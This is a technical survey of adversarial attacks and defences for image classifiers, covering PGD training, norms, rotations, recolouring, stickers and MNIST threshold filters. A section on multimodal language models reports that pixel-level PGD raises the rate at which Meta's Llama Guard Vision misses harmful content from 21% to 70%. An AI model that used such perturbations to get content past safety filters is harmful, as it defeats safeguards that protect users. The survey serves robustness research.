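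But nobody knows the true probabilities for an altered image, so in practice training still has to work from the original label. The gains have been small. RobustBench lists networks by Pang and colleagues alongside others of the same size that were also trained with a million generated images. Pang's smaller network was 1.3 points ahead in clean accuracy and 0.3 points ahead in robust accuracy. The larger one was 0.5 points ahead in clean accuracy but 0.9 points behind in robust accuracy.

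The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues is correct, but it requires the two classes to overlap after the attacker has moved the inputs. The CIFAR-10 training images do not overlap at 8/255, and clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017. This suggests that much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 comes from limited data and imperfect training. Pang and colleagues still have a point about the definition of robustness, because some altered images no longer deserve their original label.

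### Attacked images that people get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify them. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The people did not see the remaining 7,371 images, but if they would have classified all of them correctly, their average over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau that the scaling law predicts.

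The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest no longer showed a clear object.

Three colleagues are too few to give a precise figure. Their accuracy was about 25% higher on the same images before alteration, which means they still misclassified roughly one in eight. Perhaps a third of their mistakes on the attacked images would therefore have happened without the attack. The 90.46% also does not measure human robust accuracy, because AutoAttack designed the changes to fool the network. An attacker who could target a person directly might do better.

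Even so, the basic finding is convincing, because every participant who saw both versions did at least 21% worse on the attacked ones. It also fits an earlier finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Ordinary networks can be fooled by faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. Most of these patterns don't work on a robust network, so the attacker has to change features that people also use. As networks improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be on images that people also get wrong.

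With a large enough limit, an attacker can change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Once ε reaches 0.5, for example, any image can be turned uniform grey. Labels can stop fitting at much smaller limits: Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 with changes of 25/255, and the study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that this can already happen to a small share of images at 8/255.

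Differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart that a classifier can give each ball a single label, but a person might not agree with that label everywhere in the ball.

### Invariance attacks

If the true label changes inside the ball, a network that keeps its original answer is wrong, but a standard robustness test counts it as right. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to produce images that cause this error, called invariance-based adversarial examples. The usual adversarial examples change the network's answer but not the true label.

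They worked with handwritten digits, for which robust networks can withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, their program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then altered the original to look more like that image, within the per-pixel limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

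The program succeeded on 21% of the digits with an ε of 0.3 and on 37% with an ε of 0.4. The researcher succeeded on 26% and 88%. The researchers then tested several networks on the images that people now labeled differently. At 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new human label to 33% of these images, while a network trained on PGD images with the same limit gave it to none.

One network often disagreed with people on these images despite a proof that it would keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but the label that people chose only 63% of the time. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the original label remains correct for every change within the limit.

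Training with a larger ε made networks agree with people less often on these images. Even a network trained with an ε below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem, but did not remove it for networks trained with large limits. These limits are about ten times as large as 8/255, and few attacks succeeded, so the percentages are weak evidence about CIFAR-10 networks. But in CIFAR-10 too, the distance at which the true label changes differs from one image to the next. A limit small enough for every image leaves out many harmless changes to most of them, while a larger one requires the network to keep the original label on some images after it has become wrong.

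A better measure of distance would solve this only if it always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

A network with 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would therefore have to label some images as horses when people see another animal or nothing recognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such invalid images from the test. Without the 727 they found, their network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human average to 96.46%. But AutoAttack produces different images for each network, so people would have to check every new network's failures before its score could be compared with the 79.49%.

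## Image changes that the per-pixel limit leaves out

The per-pixel limit leaves out many changes that keep an image's true label the same, though it permits a few that alter it. A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after someone tilts it, darkens it or covers a corner with tape, but any of these can change some colour values by far more than 8/255. Training against the per-pixel attack protects a network well against some of these changes and hardly at all against others, and in a few cases it makes the network easier to fool.

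### Other ways to measure a change

The 8/255 box extends farther in some directions than in others. In straight-line distance, the middle of each face is 0.031 from the original CIFAR-10 image, because only one value has changed, by 8/255. Each corner is 1.74 away (√3,072 × 8/255), because all 3,072 values have changed by that much.

A change with a straight-line length of 0.5 can therefore lie inside the box or far outside it. Spreading it evenly over the whole image moves each value by about 0.009, just over two steps out of 255, while putting it all on one value moves that value by half the colour range. To fit in the box, an evenly spread change of this length must cover at least 255 values, about a twelfth of the image.

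Researchers use other norms to describe attackers who concentrate their changes. The L2 norm measures the straight-line length of the overall change, the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes, and the L0 norm counts how many values changed.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 100 values by 0.05 each | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
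| One value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best attack depends on which norm limits the attacker. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the image's values. Under a per-pixel limit, the attacker moves every value by the full amount allowed. Under an L2 limit, the best attack moves each value in proportion to its weight. Under an L1 limit, it changes only the value with the largest weight, until that value reaches the end of its range. An L0 attacker who may change ten values picks the ten that can shift the score most and moves each as far as its range allows.

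PGD adapts easily to the L2 norm. The attacker steps along the gradient instead of its sign, and scales down the whole change whenever its L2 norm exceeds the limit. The L1 norm is harder, because the steepest step changes only one value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, designed an attack that changes the values with the largest gradients at once, by equal amounts.

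Concentrated changes are effective against networks trained with the per-pixel limit. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) compared the accuracy curves that Mądry and colleagues had published for their 2017 CIFAR-10 network. An L2 attacker needed only about a tenth of the corner distance, or 0.17, to lower accuracy as far as a per-pixel attacker did. In a weighted sum, the ratio would be that low if only about 31 of the 3,072 values had any weight. A network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but per-pixel training does encourage reliance on fewer values. A per-pixel attacker gains a little from every weight, so a model can reduce that gain by ignoring most values and relying on a few strong ones, which an L1 or L0 attacker can then target.

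### Rotations and shifts

Tilting a picture slightly moves almost every edge in it, and near an edge a colour value can jump from dark to light. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate a CIFAR-10 image or a handwritten digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. Such an attack has only three settings, so they could simply try a grid of 775 combinations on every image. The table gives accuracy under the worst shift, the worst rotation and the worst combination of the two:

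| Network | Unaltered | Shift | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel PGD training | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| Digits, per-pixel PGD training | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |

Per-pixel training made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but did serious harm on the digits. Nearly all of that harm came from shifts, since both networks performed equally well under rotation alone. Engstrom and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing fell off the edge. An ordinary network still scored only 6.6%, so lost corners do not explain the low scores.

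PGD is a poor attack for rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 steps of PGD on the angle and the two shifts left accuracy at 62.7%, while trying ten random settings and keeping the worst lowered it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the settings and found many low peaks where PGD can stop. For per-pixel changes, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found peaks that were all about equally high. Testing this network with PGD alone would have overestimated its robustness by about 60 percentage points.

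Defending against rotations and shifts lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. It scored 91.3% on unaltered images, about a point below ordinary training, and 69.2% under the grid attack. Taking a majority vote over such a network's predictions on several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the image raised the worst-case score to 82%. Per-pixel training had lowered the wide 2017 network's clean accuracy far more, and its robust accuracy was much lower. The two kinds of robustness are also largely separate. When an attacker combined per-pixel PGD with a rotation and a shift, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

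### Changes of colour

People hardly notice when all the colours in a photograph change together, as they do under a different light. The attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) exploits this. The attacker chooses one rule that turns each old colour into a new one and applies it to the whole image, so pixels that start out the same colour stay the same as each other. With ordinary red, green and blue values, the rule may change each value by up to about 25/255, three times the usual limit. The attack also penalises rules that change similar colours in different ways. PGD adjusts the rule at a grid of reference colours, and the attack interpolates between them.

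A second version of the attack works in the CIELUV colour space, where distances better match the differences people see. It lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. Per-pixel training helped a lot. A network trained on per-pixel attacks at 8/255 kept 50.6% accuracy under the recolouring attack, and one trained with the TRADES loss kept 59.2%. Both did better against recolouring than against the per-pixel attack they had trained on, which left them at 30.6% and 53.6%.

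Per-pixel training even gave more protection than training on recoloured images, which left a network at 45.8%. That comparison is weak evidence about the best possible defence, because Laidlaw and Feizi took ordinary networks that were already trained and trained them further on a mixture of original and attacked images, which is a weak method. It is still plausible that per-pixel training protects against recolouring. A recolouring changes each value by a moderate amount, and the attacker can't choose the change at each pixel separately, so the attacker lacks much of the freedom that makes the per-pixel attack strong.

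The protection may not extend to larger changes. Galloway and colleagues added the same number to every value in an image, which mostly makes it lighter or darker. They reported that PGD-trained networks for digits and CIFAR-10 were more sensitive to this than undefended ones. Some of their shifts were more than 0.3 of the colour range, about three times what Laidlaw and Feizi allowed, which could explain the different result.

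Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring and per-pixel changes with a third attack, which bends the image by moving its pixels smoothly by small distances. Combining attacks defeated every network they tested. The TRADES network kept 26.6% accuracy against bending alone, 22.0% against recolouring and per-pixel changes together, and 5.7% against all three.

### Fog, snow and changes to compressed images

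An attacker can also control a computer program that draws something over the picture. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) designed four attacks of this general kind in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The fog attack adjusts the numbers that a standard graphics program uses to generate drifting fog. The snow attack sets the brightness and direction of snowflakes at random places. The Gabor attack covers the image with a texture of short stripes and adjusts their angle and width. The JPEG attack works on the JPEG form of the image, which stores each small patch as a mixture of wave patterns, and uses PGD to change the strength of each pattern by a limited amount. All four compute gradients through the drawing program, so they search for the worst fog or snow instead of choosing it at random. The resulting snowflakes were fainter than random ones and fooled the networks more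 often.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories and tested them on these four attacks, an L1 attack and a bending attack, none of which the networks had seen in training. The score for each attack, calculated over six strengths, is the network's accuracy under that attack as a percentage of the accuracy of networks trained on it.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score under per-pixel attack | Score under L2 attack | Average score under six unseen attacks |
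|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| Per-pixel, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Per-pixel training at 4/255 tripled the average score under unseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Raising the training limit from 8/255 to 32/255 improved the per-pixel score by a few points but lowered the average under unseen attacks by ten points and the score under L2 attacks by thirty. Measuring only per-pixel robustness would have missed these losses. Training on L2 changes worked better than per-pixel training and raised the score for every unseen attack except fog.

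A much expanded version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) uses all 1,000 ImageNet categories and eight main attacks. It drops fog from the main set and adds other attacks, such as overlaid wood grain and coloured polygons. The next table gives plain accuracy at medium strength for four of the attacks and the average over all eight. The ConvNeXt networks are convolutional, like ResNet-50, but newer and more accurate.

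| Network and training | Clean | Per-pixel, 4/255 | JPEG | Bending | Snow | Gabor | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, per-pixel 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, per-pixel 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 30.2% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
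| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 19.2% |

Per-pixel training gave ResNet-50 some protection against snow and bending but almost none against Gabor stripes. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that L2 training is the better baseline, but in this table its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the per-pixel network averages 10.4% and the L2 network 10.2%.

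More surprisingly, the ordinary network in the last row, which has no per-pixel robustness, came within about three points of an adversarially trained one on the average and did much better against bending and stripes. DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the highest average, 27.7%. Larger models and better general training therefore protect against some of these changes, but not against JPEG or per-pixel attacks. Even against DINOv2, the attacks succeeded on most images.

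### Stickers and the reverse failure

A patch attack changes a small area of the image by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged. In one well-known version, the attacker designs black and white stickers for a stop sign. The attacker optimises the pattern so that a traffic-sign classifier gives the sign a different label of the attacker's choice, using a mask to confine the change to the sign and a penalty to keep the colours printable.

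Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, noticed that the places where the stickers lay on the sign showed up as sharp spikes in the output of the network's first layer. Neighbouring values in that output are normally similar, so the researchers trained a small network with a penalty on the differences between them, and the first layer learned to smooth such spikes away.

They tried each wrong label as the attacker's target and recorded the one that succeeded most often. Without a defence, the stickers succeeded on 90% of stop signs. With the smoothing penalty, they succeeded on 17.5%, and on 20% when the attacker took the penalty into account. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 85.6%.

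Raju and Lipasti then attacked the same network with ordinary PGD, using ten steps and a limit of 8/255. The attack succeeded on every sign. A per-pixel pattern covers the whole image, so it leaves no isolated spike for the first layer to smooth. They also tried several related defences, including blurring the first layer's output, and PGD was equally successful against all of them.

Raju and Lipasti also trained a network on per-pixel attacks, and it resisted the stickers about as well as their own. The worst-case attack success rate was 20%, compared with 17.5% for their own network, a difference of one sign in a test set of only 40 stop signs. The per-pixel network's clean accuracy was lower, at 77.9%. They conclude that no single defence works against every attack, but one small network cannot establish that. Their results do show that protection can carry over in only one direction,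 since per-pixel training helped against stickers but a first layer trained to smooth out stickers did nothing against per-pixel changes.

### Training on several kinds of change

One possible remedy is to train on several kinds of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh tried two methods, both of which attack each training image in every permitted way. One method trains on the result with the highest loss, and the other trains on all the results. They tested combinations of norms, and combinations of per-pixel changes with rotations and shifts. Under each attack, the resulting networks' error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on that attack alone. The worst case was a network for handwritten digits trained on L1, L2 and per-pixel attacks. Training had masked its gradients, so it seemed robust to all three until attacks that don't use gradients lowered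 its accuracy to 52%.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict is unavoidable for some data. In their example, which is close to the one Tsipras and colleagues used, a small per-pixel change can reverse thousands of weak features but not the single strong one. An L1 attacker can reverse the strong feature with a change of 2, but would need far more to reverse thousands of weak ones. A classifier has to rely on one or the other, so its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

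The same example partly explains the trouble with shifts. An attacker who can move the picture by up to three pixels in each direction can put the strong feature in any of 49 places, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features. A classifier can resist these shifts by using only the weak features outside those places, but then a per-pixel attacker can reverse its answer. The theorem matches the direction of the experiments, but it does not prove that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs, which are not built like this example.

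Joint training also generalises poorly to attacks not used in training. Kang and colleagues trained on per-pixel and L2 attacks together, which took twice as much computation as L2 training alone. The best average score under their six unseen attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9, while clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Adding per-pixel attacks to L1 training reduced robustness to L1 attacks.

Attackers can also mix several kinds of change in one image. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a classifier that uses a weighted sum, an attacker who mixes two norms does no better than one who picks the better norm for each image, as long as each part of the mixture gets a matching share of the budget. Mixing per-pixel changes with rotations does help the attacker. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on recolouring, bending and per-pixel changes combined, and it scored only 3.6% under that combination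 and 7.3% under the per-pixel attack alone.

Other methods have done better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method by Madaan and colleagues in which a second network learns what noise to add during training, so that the classifier resists changes measured in several norms. On a CIFAR-10 version of the test, it scored 51.1%, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained on a single norm. The gain is probably much smaller, because elsewhere in the same paper a network of the same design scores 45.8% when trained on L2 changes and 51.5% when trained on per-pixel changes with 50 million generated images.

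A simpler method combined per-pixel adversarial training at a limit of 4/255 with PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training images. Adding PixMix raised average accuracy under unseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under unseen attacks, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training.

### Limits based on what people see

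A researcher can try to limit how different the altered image looks instead of listing kinds of change. LPIPS, a widely used measure of visual difference, runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the outputs of several hidden layers. It scales the differences by weights that its designers tuned on people's judgements of which of two distorted copies looked closer to an original.

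Perceptual adversarial training uses a distance of this kind as the attacker's limit. The attacker may change the image in any way, as long as the activations in a classifier's hidden layers change little. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet categories, where it raised average accuracy under unseen attacks from 22.6% for the best single-norm training to 26.2%. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised it to 29.5%, which means the network still misclassified about seven in ten attacked images.

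LPIPS, the measure of distance, is also a neural network, and attackers can fool it. Researchers at appliedAI, a German AI organisation, made PGD images for a classifier called VGG-16. They then made a control set by adding the changes made for one image to another, where the changes looked much the same but seldom fooled the classifier. If LPIPS measured only appearance, the two sets would have had similar scores. With VGG-16 as its internal network, LPIPS rated the adversarial images as much further from the originals. The difference almost disappeared when LPIPS used another network, but it came back for attacks that limit how much brightness moves across the image instead of how much each value changes. appliedAI concluded that comparing attacks fairly still requires asking people.

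This weakness also affects training. An attacker may find an image that is close to the original under the learned measure but looks different to a person, and the defender then trains the network to keep a label that no longer fits.

### Whether real attackers face the limit

Gilmer and colleagues found no real system whose attacker needed an undetectable change, and concluded that researchers should not present work on the per-pixel limit as security work. Most attackers can choose their own image. Kang and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who alters the pixels of an advertisement to get it past ad-blocking software. The altered advertisement has to attract customers, but nobody will compare it with the original, so the advertiser can change pixels by more than 8/255.

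The critique is right about attackers, but a precise toy problem is still worth solving. Because the per-pixel rule is exact, later researchers could show that some defences said to satisfy it did not, and could measure progress from 44% to about 75% on the same scale. They probably could not have done either with a rule that allowed "any change that people would accept".

Carlini and colleagues' defence of the limit as a minimum test is weaker here, because it works only when the new attacker can do everything the per-pixel attacker can and more. An attacker with stickers can't change most of the image, and one who rotates the image can't change pixels individually. A network can therefore fail the per-pixel test and still resist these attacks, as Raju and Lipasti's network did with stickers. Robust accuracy under the per-pixel limit is good evidence about that limit and some evidence about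 L2 changes and moderate recolouring. It is almost no evidence about rotations, which have to be tested directly.

### Models that read both images and text

Many language models now accept pictures, and PGD works on them with little change. The attacker keeps the question fixed, computes the model's loss on the answer text, and backpropagates the gradient through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels. Fox and colleagues, whose odd results for Llama 3.2 Vision were discussed earlier, also attacked LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that connects an image encoder to a language model with 13 billion weights. On 500 questions about photographs, its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% with a limit of 8/255, and to 67.4% with a limit of 128/255.

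A loss of eight points is small compared with that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which loses nearly all its accuracy at 8/255, but it probably isn't a sign of robustness. With a limit of 255/255, the attacker may replace the photograph with any other picture, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Some of those answers must have been guesses from the question alone. The scoring was also generous, because it accepted any answer that contained, or was part of, an answer people had given. The attack used at most 30 steps, and Fox and colleagues did not report a stronger one. The Llama results are even harder to interpret, because the model's developer, Meta, reports 75.2% on the full set of questions, far more than Fox and colleagues measured before the attack. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own set-up.

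Meta's Llama Guard Vision model checks pictures and text for harmful content before another model answers. Fox and colleagues report a more worrying result from Meta itself, in which PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%. Someone trying to get past such a filter may be free to make much larger changes, so 70% could well be an underestimate.

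Text has no equivalent of the ball of images within the per-pixel limit. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A colour value of 128 looks almost the same as 127 or 129, but tokens with adjacent numbers need not be similar, because a token's number is only its place in the list. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one token, which may change nothing important or, if the token is "not", may reverse the meaning.

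An attacker could instead be limited to replacing a few tokens, much like a limit on the L0 norm. With a list of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million versions that differ in one place and about 1.9 trillion that differ in two. PGD can't move through these versions in small steps because no values lie between one token and another. The model turns each token into a list of continuous numbers, and a researcher can define a ball around those numbers. But most points in that ball don't correspond to any token, so an attacker couldn't type them.

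The per-pixel limit is also measured from an original image. In the usual test, this is an unaltered photograph with a known label, and a successful attack has to stay close to it. A person trying to get a harmful answer from a language model writes the whole prompt and can attach any picture, so neither has to stay close to an original.

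## First-layer filters that erase small pixel changes

The 2017 paper that introduced PGD training also describes a network for handwritten digits that is much more robust than the CIFAR-10 network. The digit network is small enough to inspect its weights, and Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer sets faint pixels to zero. This filtering explains much of the network's robustness under the per-pixel limit, and also why it fails when an attacker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

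An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 values, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and shows a white digit on a black background. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.3, or about 77 steps out of 255. The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and then a layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test images but only 6.4% of those altered by FGSM. After PGD training, it correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered images and 89.3% of those altered by the strongest of the PGD attacks described earlier.

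### Three filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary network with two PGD-trained ones that differed only in their random starting weights. Each first-layer filter covers a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and so has 25 weights. Both robust networks used only three of their 32 filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter doesn't combine neighbouring pixels at all. It multiplies one pixel's value, x, by a constant, subtracts another constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

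output = max(0, a × x − b)

The output is zero until x passes a threshold of b/a, and then rises in a straight line. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5:

| Change to one pixel | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| White pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Black pixel raised from 0 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Black pixel raised from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

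Within the limit of 0.3, an attacker can't change a black pixel enough for it to pass through the filter. A white pixel becomes weaker but still passes through, so the later layers can still tell ink from background. A single black pixel changed by 0.6 does pass through, and one changed by 1 is identical to ink.

Tramèr and Boneh inspected the first-layer filters of one of the two robust networks. The filters are approximately 0.6 × (x − 0.3), 1.34 × (x − 0.3) and 0.86 × (x − 0.7), with negative results set to zero. A black pixel raised to 0.3 still gives zero in all three. A white pixel normally gives 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26, and lowering it to 0.7 reduces these to 0.24, 0.54 and 0. The first layer therefore erases changes to the background, which makes up most of the image, but passes changes to the digit on to the rest of the network, which has to handle them.

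The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 are the highest value a black pixel can reach and the lowest value a white pixel can reach under the training limit. They leave no margin for larger changes, and the network's accuracy drops sharply soon after the attacker's limit passes 0.3. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that changes of at most 0.34 per pixel were enough to fool the network on half of the test images.

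PGD training changed other layers too. In the second layer, only the weights connected to the three active filters mattered, and their values covered a much wider range than in the ordinary network. In the output layer, both robust networks learned similar, very uneven biases, which are constants added to each digit's score. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack than others and that the network learned to predict those digits less readily.

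Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Schott and colleagues had more success with thresholding. They trained an ordinary network on images in which they had set every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1, and applied the same rule when testing it. Without adversarial training, the network kept 64% accuracy under many attacks with a limit of 0.3. Its remaining weakness probably comes from grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, because an attack within the limit can push a value between 0.2 and 0.8 across 0.5. Mądry and colleagues give no details of their attempt, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but a threshold alone can account for much of the robustness if the rest of the network has learned to work with it.

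### Attacks that change a few pixels a lot

Schott and colleagues attacked the robust network that Mądry's group had released, and compared it with an ordinary network and their own network for black-and-white images. Except in the last row, the figures combine all the attacks they tried under each limit:

| Limit on the attacker | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | Black-and-white network |
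|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Per-pixel, 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 64% |
| L2, 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 3% |
| L0, 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 38% |
| Random black and white specks, 12 pixels | 91% | 56% | 88% |

An attacker who could change any 12 of the 784 pixels fooled the PGD-trained network every time, and needed only four pixels for a typical image, compared with nine for the ordinary network. The attack, called the Pointwise Attack, adds random black and white specks until the network gives a wrong label, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the label wrong. Even the random specks alone hurt the PGD-trained network far more than the ordinary one.

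The filters may explain this. A filter in an ordinary network adds up 25 pixels, so one stray white pixel has a limited effect on the total. A filter with a single non-zero weight passes that pixel on at full strength, as if it were part of a stroke. Schott and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the result for random specks, which no property of the attack can explain.

An attacker doesn't need access to the network's weights to exploit the weakness. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial images for three ordinary networks of the same design and tried them on the PGD-trained network. Their attack, EAD, penalises the L1 and L2 norms of the change, which favours large changes to few pixels. It fooled the PGD-trained network on 94.5% of digits with an average L1 norm of 34, equivalent to turning 34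 black pixels white. A weaker version of EAD, with an average L1 norm of 19, succeeded on 39.9%. PGD images made for the same ordinary networks succeeded on 99.9%, but only with a per-pixel limit of 0.8 and an average L1 norm of 270, enough to cover the whole picture in noise.

Sharma and Chen also tried to retrain the network with larger per-pixel limits. At 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35%, with or without an attack. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network had almost certainly learned to answer "1" every time. PGD training probably got stuck before it found useful thresholds. Sharma and Chen attribute the failure to the changes being large enough for people to see clearly, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a threshold of 0.5 would still separate black pixels raised to 0.4 from white ones lowered to 0.6. The digit network described earlier, which has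 a proof covering changes of up to 0.4, also shows that training at this limit is possible.

### How thresholds mislead an attack

The 2017 paper reported that the digit network also resisted L2 attacks, with good accuracy even at a limit of 4.5. According to Schott and colleagues, the paper's results imply that an attacker needs an L2 change of more than 5 to fool the network on half of the images. They found that 1.4 was enough, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network.

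The original figure was so high because it came from PGD, which relies on gradients, and the thresholds mask them. While a background pixel is below 0.3, raising it slightly has no effect on the filters' output, so its gradient is zero or close to it. PGD therefore has little or no gradient to follow, even though raising the pixel past 0.3 would change the output a great deal. Suppose the attacker has an L2 limit of 1.5. Raising 25 background pixels by 0.3 reaches the limit without affecting the output. Raising nine of them by 0.5 also reaches the limit and gets through two of the three filters, but the attacker can't tell from the gradient at the original image which nine to choose.

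Under the per-pixel limit, the same thresholds do not hinder PGD. No permitted change can take a black pixel past 0.3, so PGD loses very little by ignoring the black background, and the gradients for the white pixels are accurate. Tramèr and Boneh use this to argue against Li and colleagues' earlier explanation that PGD fails because the network's gradients are generally small. Small gradients would not explain why PGD works well under one norm and badly under another.

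Tramèr and Boneh trained their own digit networks and tested them with both PGD and the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's labels. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The table gives accuracy under an L2 limit of 2:

| Training | PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
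| Ordinary | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Per-pixel PGD | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 PGD | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Judged by PGD alone, the network trained on per-pixel changes looks more robust to L2 attacks than the one trained on L2 attacks, but its real accuracy against them is about the same as an ordinary network's. The Boundary Attack is usually weaker than PGD, as the other rows show, so its success here is strong evidence of gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh also plotted the loss around individual digits and found flat areas separated by sudden steps, as expected from the thresholds.

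A network can also lower its loss in PGD training by defeating the attack without becoming robust. The network in the table, trained on L2 PGD images, could have reached a lower training loss by learning thresholds, which would have hidden its weaknesses from the attack, but it happened to learn something else and became robust. When Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on per-pixel, L1 and L2 attacks together, the networks did learn thresholds and masked their gradients, which explains the misleading scores described in the previous section.

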